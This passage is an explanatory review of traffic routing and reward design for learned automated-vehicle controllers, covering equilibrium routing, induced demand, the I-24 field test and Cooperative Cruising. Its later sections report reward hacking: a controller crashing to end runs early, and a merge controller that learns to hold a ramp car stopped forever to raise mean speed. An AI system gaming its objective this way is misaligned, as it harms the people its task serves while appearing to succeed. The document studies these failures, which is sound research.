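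Planners could also have drivers take turns on the slow routes, as Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) propose in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*. If everyone in the example took the 1.2-hour detour two days in five, each would average 0.84 hours, less than at equilibrium. In a simulation of Barcelona, taking turns saved 670 vehicle-hours compared with the equilibrium. Half of the cycles took 11 days or less to even out, but 5% took more than 90. A simpler rule that gives longer routes to whoever has been luckiest so far removed over 93% of the initial inequality within ten days.

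The scheme works only if the same people make the same trip repeatedly, and it does not account for how urgent each trip is. A driver whose turn to take the detour falls on the day of a hospital appointment has a good reason to skip the detour.

### Adding automated vehicles

Automated vehicles could make such routing easier, because a central system can send them instructions that they will follow. In mixed traffic, human drivers still choose their own routes. Suppose that 20% of the vehicles in the example are automated and a planner sends them all on the detour. The bridge then takes 0.8 hours and the average journey takes 0.88 hours, which is three-quarters of the possible saving. But journeys take 20% longer than before for passengers in the automated vehicles and 20% less time for the human drivers.

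Taking turns doesn't solve this when few vehicles are automated. Until automated vehicles make up 40% of the traffic, all of them have to take the detour every day to bring traffic as close as possible to the optimum. Above 40% they can take turns, but their passengers are better off than at the old equilibrium only once more than 60% of vehicles are automated. Anyone given the choice has a reason to pick a car that doesn't obey the planner.

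Automated vehicles might instead choose routes selfishly, as people do, and differ from human-driven vehicles only in following more closely, so that more of them fit on a road. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, prove that replacing human-driven vehicles with automated ones never raises total delay if everyone has the same origin and destination and automation increases every road's capacity by the same proportion. Each automated vehicle then acts like a fraction of an ordinary one, so the replacement has the same effect as a fall in demand.

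If either condition fails, total delay can rise. Mehr and Horowitz's clearest example has three places, A, B and C. Drivers from A to C can take a direct road or go through B. Only the vehicles that travel from A to B are automated, and the road they use can carry four times as many automated vehicles as ordinary ones. The travel times below, in arbitrary units, follow from their figures if delay on each road rises linearly with traffic.

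| Journey | Drivers | Time with no automation | Time with all A-to-B vehicles automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| Total for all drivers | 127 | 10,676 | 10,829 |

Traffic from A to B speeds up, so more drivers bound for C go through B. They save time, but they crowd the road from B to C, where 90 other drivers have no alternative. Total delay rises by 1.4%. Mehr and Horowitz point out that A to B could be the commute of a wealthy neighbourhood where people buy automated cars first. Residents of other neighbourhoods would then lose time because of a technology they don't own.

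Total delay can also rise with a single origin and destination if automation helps some roads more than others. This is a form of Braess's paradox, in which extra capacity on one link draws in so many drivers that everyone's journey becomes slower. Mehr and Horowitz show that if automation adds the same proportion of capacity everywhere and delays rise linearly with traffic, total delay cannot exceed 4/3 of its level without automation, however unevenly the automated vehicles are spread over the journeys. These results show that harm is possible, but not how often it would happen on real roads.

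The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to total travel time under the best possible routing. In the bridge example it is 1/0.84, or 1.19. With one type of vehicle and delays that rise linearly with traffic, it never exceeds 4/3. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, show that this limit fails in mixed traffic. If a human-driven vehicle causes at most $k$ times as much congestion as an automated one, or the reverse, the limit becomes $4/(4-k)$ for $k$ below 4. At $k=2$, selfish routing can take up to twice as long in total as the best routing.

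*Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) uses an example with two roads to show how large the gap between selfish and optimal routing can become. There are 100 human drivers and 400 automated vehicles. One road always takes an hour. Automated vehicles cause no congestion on the other, so its travel time depends only on the number of human drivers, and it reaches an hour when all 100 use it. Selfish routing puts everyone on this second road, for a total of 500 hours. The optimum puts the humans on the first road and the automated vehicles on the second, where they take no time, for a total of 100 hours. The ratio is 5, and it grows without limit as the human share shrinks. The zero travel time is unrealistic, and the example doesn't show that automated vehicles made anything worse. They made a better outcome possible, but to reach it somebody would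 have to keep human drivers off the faster road, probably with tolls or a ban.

### A learned router that counts the harm to others

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested routing with reinforcement learning on simulated maps of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. The Ingolstadt simulation has 1,035 vehicles, and each chooses among four routes. Human drivers first learn from 300 days of commuting. Some of them then switch to automated vehicles, which train for 10,000 simulated days and take a 100-day test. Each automated vehicle $i$ receives the reward

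$$r_i=-e_i-\beta m_i$$

where $e_i$ is its own travel time and $m_i$ is the time it adds to everyone else's journey. To calculate $m_i$, the simulator runs the same day again without that vehicle. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the harm to others counts.

| Weight $\beta$ (Ingolstadt, 40% automated) | Human drivers' trips | Automated vehicles' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
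| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

When automated vehicles route selfishly, average journey time falls, but people who still drive themselves lose time. Giving a small weight to others' travel time removes about a third of that loss. Psarou and colleagues report that automated vehicles also gain from acting socially, and that this recurred across cities and repeated runs. This benefit is much less clear than the one to human drivers. In Ingolstadt, the automated vehicles' gain rose by only 0.05 percentage points, far less than the variation of about 0.7 points between the three runs.

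At $\beta=1$ the reward counts a vehicle's full effect on total travel time, so in theory this weight should give the best total. In Provins, however, smaller weights gave a better one. A plausible reason is that $m_i$ is hard to learn from, because it adds up small changes in hundreds of other journeys, many of them accidental. A reward that matches the designers' goal exactly can therefore train vehicles less well than one that matches it loosely.

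It also takes a lot of computation, since 414 automated vehicles need more than four million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced this by giving the social term only to the vehicles whose route choices affected the total most. When they gave it to the top 10%, those vehicles' trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated vehicles' trips became 4.2% shorter. This recreates Roughgarden's martyrs, because the passengers whose vehicles affect traffic most have longer trips when those vehicles take that effect into account.

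The human drivers in this experiment stopped learning once the automated vehicles arrived, so they could not switch routes. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) describes simulations in which human drivers could switch. Some did, and the effect depended on where they were going. Journeys became slower in some parts of the network and stayed the same or became quicker in others, so even a separate average for human drivers can hide the fact that some of them have slower journeys.

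### Faster roads attract more driving

All these models fix the number of trips in advance. Over several years, people respond to a faster road by travelling further or more often, and businesses send more lorries. Transport researchers call this extra traffic induced traffic and measure it with an elasticity, the percentage change in driving for each 1% of extra road. An elasticity of 1 means driving grows as fast as the road network.

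Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, estimated how much driving increases when US cities gain roads. Governments tend to build roads where they expect traffic to grow anyway, which would bias a simple comparison. The study therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that influenced where highways went but shouldn't otherwise affect how much people drive now. It found that driving rises in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, give the estimated elasticity as 1.03 and examine how unobserved differences affect it. Hedgehog Cycling's 2022 summary of the study, also titled *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, gives a lower elasticity for other major urban roads, between 0.67 and 0.89.

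Diversion from other streets accounts for only about 10% of the extra traffic, according to the same summary. Trucking accounts for 19 to 29%, changes in how much individuals drive for 9 to 39%, and people moving to the area for 5 to 21%. Duranton and Turner conclude that neither new roads nor more public transport is likely to relieve congestion, which leaves charging drivers for congested roads as the main remedy. The extra trips are worth something to the people who make them, but because of them a city can build a lot of road and barely change its average speed.

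### Why California stopped counting delay

California faced this problem in its environmental reviews, which public agencies carry out before approving a building or a road. For decades agencies judged traffic mainly by level of service, which grades a road or junction from A to F by delay or crowding. The grade covers the places near a project and usually the busiest hour.

This penalised the wrong projects. A block of flats in a city centre adds cars to junctions that are already busy, so it could fail even if its residents mostly walk or take the bus. An estate on the edge of town adds cars to quiet junctions and could pass, though its residents drive long distances every day. The usual remedy for a bad grade was to widen the road or junction, which made walking harder and attracted more traffic.

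In 2013 the legislature passed Senate Bill 743 to replace the measure, and the new rules applied statewide from July 2020. Delay to cars no longer counts as an environmental harm for most projects. Agencies instead estimate vehicle miles travelled, the total distance people drive because of the project. State guidance suggested that new housing and offices aim for 15% fewer miles per person than existing development. Agencies kept some discretion over which measure to use for projects that add road capacity, even though the evidence on induced traffic concerns these projects.

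Critics, including homebuilders and The Two Hundred, a group of civil rights advocates, argue that the rules raise the price of new homes in outlying areas, where many lower-income and minority families can afford to buy but have no practical alternative to driving. Rural communities make a similar complaint. Others object that the estimates depend heavily on travel models, and that residents still care about traffic queues near their homes. Cities can still use level of service in their own planning, outside environmental review. Distance is also an imperfect proxy, because a mile driven to a hospital counts the same as a mile driven by an empty robotaxi circling the block.

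### What a score over minutes leaves out

A learned controller's objective is much like level of service. It covers a short stretch of road for a few minutes, and simulated demand doesn't depend on how well traffic flows. The controller therefore gets full credit for any extra capacity, even if new traffic would later fill it.

The 7.5% gain in capacity that Kumar and colleagues simulated shows how much this can matter. On a road that is exactly at its nominal capacity, the Bureau of Public Roads formula implies that 7.5% more capacity cuts delay by 25% if traffic stays the same. If driving responds with an elasticity of 0.67, traffic grows by 5% and the cut in delay shrinks to 9%. With an elasticity of 1.03 it vanishes. (This assumes that people respond to closer following as they do to new lanes, which nobody can yet check at scale. Passengers who can work or sleep on the way might respond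 more strongly.)

Longer training runs would not fix this, because discounting gives distant rewards almost no weight and no traffic simulator can reliably predict where people will live in ten years. It seems more sensible to treat the score as a measure of short-run performance and manage the amount of driving separately, for example with road pricing.

The choice of short-run measure still matters, because average speed can rise without reducing journey times. Wardrop reported measurements from two one-way systems. On Holland Road in London, average speed rose by 20% and average distance by 10%, while journey times fell by 10%. In Slough, speed rose by 10%, but drivers had to travel 21% further and their journeys took 10% longer. Both systems would have counted as improvements under a routing reward based on average speed.

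## Efficiency terms in learned vehicle controllers

Researchers usually choose an efficiency term to suit the road they simulate. *Can ChatGPT Enable ITS?* (2023) gives an expert's reward function for each of three common mixed-traffic settings. On a ring road, the function rewards high average speed with little acceleration. At a bottleneck, it rewards outflow, the number of vehicles that get through. At a junction without signals, it penalises delay and stationary vehicles. Other researchers reward low energy use, closeness to a desired speed for the whole road, or only the automated vehicle's own speed.

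Outflow makes more sense at a bottleneck than on a ring, where it would mean nothing because no car leaves. At a bottleneck, fewer vehicles often get through once too many arrive, and outflow measures that loss directly. But Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cooperative Cruising* that average throughput can hide a jam if the simulation runs long enough for the queue to clear, because all the vehicles get through in the end.

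### A desired speed for the whole road

Project Flow is the software that Wu and colleagues built for training controllers in simulated traffic. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out a Flow reward for reducing stop-and-go waves, in a hypothetical deployment at a freeway exit:

$$r(t)=\lVert v_{\text{des}}\rVert-\lVert v_{\text{des}}-v(t)\rVert-\alpha\sum_i\max\left[h_{\max}-h_i(t),\,0\right]$$

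The first term is a constant, the score when all traffic moves at the desired speed. The second subtracts the distance between the desired speed and the actual one. The double bars suggest that $v(t)$ is a list of every vehicle's speed, in which case the reward is higher when traffic is even as well as fast. For example, with four cars and a desired speed of 10 m/s, the first two terms come to 10 if all four drive at 5 m/s, but 5.9 if two drive at 10 m/s and two stand still. The average speed is 5 m/s in both cases, so they would score the same under the plain average that *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-grained Advisory Autonomy* (2023) uses on its ring.

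The third term penalizes each automated vehicle by $\alpha$ for every metre that its headway $h_i$, the distance to the car in front, falls below $h_{\max}$. Short headways tend to set off waves, because a driver who follows closely has to brake hard when the car ahead slows. Unlike the second term, which rewards the result, this term therefore rewards a means of preventing jams. With a large $\alpha$, automated vehicles would keep long gaps even when no wave was likely.

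The designer also has to choose the desired speed. On a 230-metre ring with 22 cars, each five metres long, the driver model described earlier allows a uniform speed of about 3.5 m/s. A target of 2 m/s would reward needlessly slow driving. Traffic could not reach 10 m/s, but setting that as the target would still reward faster and more even driving. *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) uses the uniform speed itself as the target for its simulated rings, but on a real freeway that speed changes with the traffic.

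FollowerStopper, the hand-written controller in Stern and colleagues' ring experiment, drives at a set speed and slows down when safety requires it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a run in which the researchers lowered the set speed to 7.5 m/s after 415 seconds and the wave died down again. Average fuel consumption was then 14.1 litres per 100 km, the lowest they recorded with FollowerStopper. In another run, a person controlled the same car and damped the wave, and consumption fell from 21.8 to 17.9 litres per 100 km. It returned to 21.6 when the driver stopped damping the wave. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that FollowerStopper cut speed variance by 50 to 80% and fuel consumption by 20 to 40%, so the 40% saving that Wu and colleagues cite is the top of the range.

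These before-and-after comparisons are convincing because little else changed during a run. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports the same pattern, with the wave disappearing soon after the control came on and reappearing after it went off. But a single-lane ring is an easy case, because other cars can't cut into the gap that the automated car opens and none are waiting to join the road.

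### One car's progress or everyone's

Since nobody can overtake on a single-lane ring, all the cars have the same average speed over a long run, and rewarding the automated car's own speed is nearly the same as rewarding everyone's. At a bottleneck the two rewards differ, because a car can get ahead of others without increasing the number that get through. *EnduRL* (2023) uses the average speed of all vehicles on its ring but the automated vehicle's own speed at its bottleneck.

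The algorithm learns quickly from an own-speed reward because the car's actions affect its speed almost at once. A shared total is closer to what the designers want but much harder to learn from. Suppose 100 automated cars all receive the total delay as their score, and each car's choice adds or removes one minute. If the other 99 cars choose at random, their choices typically shift the total by about ten minutes, so it would take several hundred runs to tell with reasonable confidence whether one particular car had helped.

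The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of determining how much each action contributed to the reward. Traffic waves travel slowly, which delays the effects of a car's actions and makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues note that an action can take hundreds of steps to have a meaningful effect on the reward, and by then the car has taken hundreds of other actions. Psarou and colleagues' router needed millions of extra simulations to get around this problem.

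A less demanding compromise is to count only the vehicles a car is most likely to affect. For a car that smooths traffic in a single lane, these are the vehicles behind it.

### The I-24 controller

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) used this compromise for Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In its one-lane simulator, the first car replays speeds that an instrumented car recorded on the freeway. One automated car and 24 simulated human drivers follow it. The simulated drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that make waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s.

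The automated car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It also receives target speeds for its current position and for points up to a kilometre ahead. A program called the speed planner calculates these from commercial traffic data that arrive about three minutes late. Once a second during training, the network chooses an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². The reward at each step is

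$$r=-0.06\,\bar{E}-0.02\,a^2-0.6\,P-0.005\,g$$

The four terms are:

- the average fuel use $\bar{E}$ of 25 vehicles, the automated car and its 24 followers
- the square of the automated car's acceleration $a$, for comfort and as a second proxy for fuel use
- a fixed penalty for a gap outside an allowed range, where $P$ is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too short or too long and 0 otherwise
- a small penalty proportional to the time gap $g$, which is the gap divided by the car's speed (this term applies only above 10 metres and 1 m/s).

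The largest allowed gap is 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. The smallest depends on both cars' speeds and is 30 metres when both drive at 30 m/s. Outside this range, a hand-written override makes the car accelerate or brake.

The hardest braking is penalized by 0.18 per step and leaving the allowed range by 0.6, so the third term works almost like a ban. The fourth term is a mild preference, since stretching the time gap from two seconds to six adds a penalty of only 0.02, the same as accelerating at 1 m/s². Lichtlé and colleagues found the coefficients by testing many combinations. They ran each one from four to eight random starting points because some runs got stuck on poor policies.

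### Why fuel use alone was not enough

The team ultimately wanted better fuel economy for the traffic as a whole. A single score at the end of each run would measure that directly but give the algorithm little to learn from, so they rewarded low fuel use at every step instead. Jang and colleagues argue that the two objectives are equivalent because the score covers a fixed length of road. But Lichtlé and colleagues' training runs last a fixed 50 seconds, and a car that covers less distance in that time generally burns less fuel. A car can even minimise its fuel use by stopping, which also stops everyone behind it.

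Jang and colleagues list five successive versions of the controller, with results from simulation. The last is the one they put on the road.

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own fuel use and acceleration only | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | Fixed bonus for every step, and a penalty for gaps outside the allowed range | Crashes and large gaps continue, and most controllers worsen fuel economy |
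| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 followers included | No crashes or stopping, 20% more miles per gallon overall, but the car keeps the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Penalty that grows with the gap | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 | Penalty for departing from the speed planner's target | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |

In version 1, every step lowered the score, so the controller could limit its losses by crashing to end the run, which is reward hacking. Version 2 added a bonus for each extra step, but it was not enough to stop the crashes.

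Some version 2 controllers saved fuel for the automated car without reducing the total used by all vehicles. The total fell in version 3, which included the following vehicles in the reward. But version 3 also had a longer planning horizon and more information about the car ahead, so the shared reward may not account for all of the improvement.

Counting 24 followers has its own limits. If a slowdown takes about a second to pass from each car to the next, it reaches the last follower after about 24 seconds. The reward therefore misses part of the effect of anything the car does in roughly the last 24 seconds of a 50-second run. The effect may also fade along the line. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a learned controller reduced speed variation by over 50% for the second vehicle in the platoon but by only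 about 8% for the seventh.

### Fuel savings and lost throughput

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller in simulation on six recorded drives not used for training. Each test had 200 vehicles, and the baseline was the same traffic with no automated cars. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all vehicles together.

| Recorded drive | 10% automated | 10%, with lane changes | 4% automated | 4%, with lane changes |
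|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 7.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 14.5% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 13.2% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 29.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The headline result is a fuel saving of over 15% on drives with many waves when 4% of vehicles are automated. Two of the six drives reach that level, and only one does when other cars can change lanes. These percentages are gains in miles per gallon, which are larger than the corresponding cuts in fuel use, so a 15.4% gain means about 13% less fuel for the same distance. With 4% of vehicles automated, the average gain across the six drives is 11% without lane changes and 9% with them. These averages are probably a better guide to ordinary traffic, if the six drives are typical of it.

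An automated car needs room to absorb a wave by rolling on while the car ahead brakes, and that room reduces the number of vehicles that pass per hour. On the sixth drive, with 4% of vehicles automated, throughput fell by 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues found that permitting a larger gap saves more fuel but usually reduces throughput more. Throughput was highest when human drivers could change lanes and fill the gaps, but on most drives these lane changes also reduced the fuel saving.

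As a rough example of a 5% loss in throughput, suppose 7,200 vehicles an hour want to use a four-lane freeway that can just carry them, and throughput falls to 6,840. After an hour, 360 vehicles are waiting to enter, and the total wait has reached 180 vehicle-hours. If each of the other vehicles drives 10 km and normally uses 0.8 litres of fuel, a 13% saving comes to about 710 litres. That is about four litres for each hour of waiting, which few drivers would consider a good trade. The balance improves if the smooth stretch is longer, and on a road with spare capacity the lost throughput may not delay anyone. The reward doesn't reflect the difference between these cases, because it contains no term for the vehicles waiting to enter.

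Jang and colleagues' simulations show a sharper conflict between fuel economy and speed. They tested a network trained for slow traffic, both alone and combined with a second network that takes over above 60 mph. They later used the combination on the road. The table compares each setup with human traffic, using one of their two speed planners and with 4% of vehicles automated.

| Simulated traffic | Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed | Throughput |
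|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed network | +7% | +9% | +15% |
| Bottleneck | Combination | +3% | +9% | +15% |
| Stop-and-go wave | Low-speed network | +23% | −2% | +2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | Combination | +21% | −2% | +2% |
| Free-flowing | Low-speed network | +34% | −28% | +2% |
| Free-flowing | Combination | 0% | 0% | +2% |

(Jang and colleagues print smaller fuel percentages because they divide by the improved figure instead of the original one.)

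In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network saved fuel by slowing all vehicles from 72 to 52 mph, which makes a trip take 38% longer. The second network prevented this. The team noticed the problem because they measured speed and throughput separately from fuel.

In the bottleneck test, fuel economy, speed and throughput all improved together. Larger gaps reduce throughput only if they reach the narrowest part of the road and leave some of its capacity unused. In an earlier simulation of a California freeway, which Jang and colleagues also describe, making 10% of vehicles automated cut average fuel use by 25% without reducing throughput. In that simulation, a low speed limit at the downstream end created the traffic waves and probably limited the flow regardless of how the cars upstream drove.

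### What the road test measured

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES tested learned controllers in the morning rush hour on I-24. According to the Department of Energy's project overview, *CIRCLES*, it aimed to cut energy use by at least 10%. More than 80 Nissan Rogues ran the controller on Wednesday and Thursday of the test week, and 100 ran it on Friday. On Thursday, the speed planner's server responded slowly or not at all.

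The cars did not use the controller with the four-term reward. To be able to use about 100 cars instead of a few, the team had to work through the cars' built-in adaptive cruise control. The deployed version chose a set speed and one of three following gaps, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds, and the cruise control did the rest. Its reward was

$$r=1-w_1a^2-w_2(v-v_{\text{target}})^2-w_3\bar{E}-w_4P$$

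where $v$ is the car's speed, $w_1$ to $w_4$ are weights, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

This reward adds the fixed bonus and the target speed to the four-term reward and drops the mild penalty on the time gap. The car's own cruise control now limited how it followed the vehicle ahead, which may have made that penalty less necessary. The savings of over 15% therefore come from simulations of a different controller.

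Along 4.2 miles of freeway, 276 cameras recorded the position and speed of passing vehicles, producing about 600,000 tracks each morning. The average track lasted only 18 seconds, partly because the software often split one vehicle's journey into several pieces. The cameras could not measure fuel use, so Jang and colleagues estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

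They also had no good comparison for what traffic would have done without the automated cars. No controllers ran on the Tuesday, but only because the weather was bad, and traffic varies a lot from day to day anyway. So the team compared vehicles by how far they were behind the nearest controlled car. Close behind one, average speed was lower, speeds varied less, and estimated fuel use per second was lower and less variable. On Friday, among vehicles moving at less than 23 m/s, the spread of speeds and accelerations was about 16% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. (This takes the square root of the team's own measure of spread, which was 29% smaller.)

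These results are consistent with the cars smoothing traffic, but they don't establish a fuel saving. Slower cars usually burn less fuel per second but can still burn more per kilometre. A car that uses 1 ml a second at 10 m/s needs 100 ml per kilometre, while one that uses 0.9 ml a second at 8 m/s needs about 112. The comparison could also be misleading because a fleet bunches up in dense traffic, so a vehicle close to a controlled car is more likely to be in a jam, where speeds are low whatever the controller does. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that further analysis could change them.

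*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars, not across all traffic on the freeway. Since the cameras did not measure fuel use, this figure must also depend on an energy model.

The same test week included a car with a hand-written controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that this one car, in one of the freeway's four lanes, reduced the variation in speed. If both results hold, traffic became smoother because some cars drove differently, and it is unclear how much learning contributed.

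The cameras have since made it possible to study potential savings without automated cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses recordings from May to July 2024 and releases a virtual vehicle into the recorded traffic every four seconds, producing over 500,000 realistic stop-and-go journeys. This approach can estimate how much pollution the waves cause, but not how much a particular controller would remove.

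### Merges and junctions

Veksler and colleagues designed Cooperative Cruising for places where a ramp joins a freeway. A central controller receives the average speed and density of traffic on 21 stretches of road, each about 100 metres long. Every 2.5 seconds it sends a time gap of between 1.5 and 6 seconds to the automated vehicles on two stretches before the merge. The vehicles' cruise control then makes room for other vehicles to change lanes.

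The final measure of success is average speed compared with human traffic. A vehicle's average speed is only known once it has finished its journey, so the reward uses delay, which the simulator can calculate at every step:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\frac{v_t^{(i)}-v_{\text{free}}}{v_{\text{free}}}\,\Delta t$$

Here $v_{\text{free}}$ is the speed limit, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $C$ is a constant that scales the total. A vehicle at half the speed limit loses half a second every second. The sum includes all $N_t$ vehicles that should have entered the road by time $t$. Those still waiting to enter count as stationary, so they lose a full second every second. If the sum left them out, the controller could raise the score by keeping vehicles off the road. The I-24 reward has no such term.

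Cooperative Cruising also avoids part of the credit assignment problem. Because a single controller makes all the choices, the algorithm doesn't have to determine which of many cars improved the outcome, but it still has to determine which of the controller's earlier choices did.

Veksler and colleagues simulated 2 km of I-24 with 20% to 100% of vehicles automated. They compared the learned controller with human traffic and with a simpler controller that sends one fixed time gap, tuned for the best result, whenever vehicles approach on the ramp.

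| Simulated merge | Fixed time gap | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Into one lane | Faster than human traffic across the shares tested | Better than the fixed gap from 40% automated, up to 13% faster than human traffic |
| Into four lanes | Faster than human traffic only at low shares or at 100% | Better than the fixed gap and human traffic at every share tested, up to 7% faster than human traffic |

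The fixed gap is a good baseline because it shows what learning adds to leaving more room. On a single lane with few automated vehicles, learning added little or nothing. The two largest gains, 13% and 7%, come from roads with only automated vehicles, so they are weak evidence about mixed traffic.

Veksler and colleagues ran each case 30 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the main differences. The simulated drivers are a bigger source of uncertainty. The researchers adjusted how aggressively these drivers change lanes until the traffic looked realistic to them, and this setting had a large effect on speed and throughput in their tests. The simulated vehicles also obey every request for a longer gap, whereas real passengers might switch the system off if other cars kept cutting in. The researchers left earlier methods out of the comparison because those had done worse than human traffic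 in their evaluations.

Longer gaps reduced throughput in Lichtlé and colleagues' simulation but increased speed in the Cooperative Cruising simulation, probably because the two controllers use them at different places and times. Cooperative Cruising lengthens gaps just before a merge, where they help other vehicles change lanes without forcing anyone to brake hard. The I-24 controller keeps longer gaps wherever they help absorb a wave, and some of that space goes unused.

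Researchers often reward controllers at junctions for a total across all vehicles. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses total throughput as the first term of its reward and aims for one controller that works at junctions with different numbers of roads and lanes. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (2021) varied the traffic instead, with 16 combinations of flow on the two crossing roads. This matters because a policy that works well when both roads are equally busy may do badly when one is nearly empty.

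An efficiency term shared by all vehicles can still produce strange behaviour. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives equal weight to the speeds of automated and human-driven vehicles, to encourage cooperation. During training, automated vehicles on the main road learned to stop far from the junction whenever a human-driven vehicle appeared on the side road, so that the human driver could cross an empty junction. This helped the human driver but seriously disrupted traffic on the main road. The researchers call this an unintended local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve even though a much better one exists. They added a penalty for any automated vehicle that drops below 1 m/s with no vehicle in front of it.

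## How controllers exploit a faulty measure of traffic

The junction researchers found their problem by accident, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) caused similar failures on purpose in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to find out when they occur. For each test they wrote a true reward, representing what the designers wanted, and a proxy with a deliberate fault. They trained controllers on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

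### Four faulty traffic rewards

Four of the nine proxies concern traffic. The simulations run in Project Flow and use the Intelligent Driver Model for human drivers. There are two road layouts. In one, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. In the other, one to four automated vehicles drive among 10 to 20 human-driven ones on a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The controller receives the position and speed of each automated vehicle and of the vehicles directly in front of and behind it, and sets each automated vehicle's acceleration. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration.

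Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three types:

- Wrong weights: the proxy contains the right goals but gives one of them too little or too much importance.
- Wrong concept: the proxy measures a different quantity, such as speed in place of travel time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures only part of the area or period that matters. A city that monitors speeds on highways alone may push congestion onto local streets.

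They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Wrong weights | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Wrong weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Mean speed replaces mean commute time | Wrong concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, suddenly |

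The first row shows that an imperfect reward can be good enough. Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking where the proxy and the true reward were highly correlated, and smooth driving and short commutes probably go together in this simulation. The last row resembles the earlier example in which total travel time excluded the ramp queue. If only speeds near the merge count, a controller could raise those speeds by holding cars back upstream.

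### The car that never merges

The third row is the best-known case. When the reward is mean speed, small networks learn to merge the automated car, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learn to stop the car on the ramp and keep it there. Highway drivers no longer have to make room for it, and since they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, mean speed rises. The car's passengers and anyone stuck behind them never reach their destinations.

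Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road and one on the ramp, each with 600 metres to go.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 main-road cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Mean speed | 24.8 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Mean travel time | 24.3 s | 33.3 s after five minutes, and still rising |

A car's speed can't fall below zero, so stopping the ramp car lowers the sum of the speeds by at most 20 m/s, but its travel time can grow without limit. After an hour, the mean travel time in the last column would be over three minutes, while the mean speed would still be 28.6 m/s. Stopping the car raises mean speed as long as each of the other 20 cars gains more than 1 m/s. With only five cars on the main road, each would have to gain more than 4 m/s, so the trick works best on a busy highway with a quiet ramp.

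A short wait could be reasonable. The main-road cars save four seconds each, or 80 seconds altogether. If the ramp car waits less than 80 seconds and then merges into a gap without slowing anyone, total travel time also falls. Ramp meters rely on the same trade. But unlike mean speed, total travel time gives the controller a growing reason to let the car go as it waits.

In a longer simulation, more cars arrive behind the stopped one, and each adds a speed of zero to the average. But once the ramp is full, later arrivals can't enter the simulated road, so an average over the vehicles on the road leaves them out. The Cooperative Cruising reward avoids this by assigning a speed of zero to vehicles that should have entered but couldn't.

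Rewarding mean speed can be safe on one road and harmful on another. Wu and colleagues rewarded it on their ring, where it works well because a car that stops soon stops all the others, which lowers the mean speed. On a ramp, a car can stop without blocking most of the others, so the reward does less to discourage stopping.

### Sudden changes and misleading correlations

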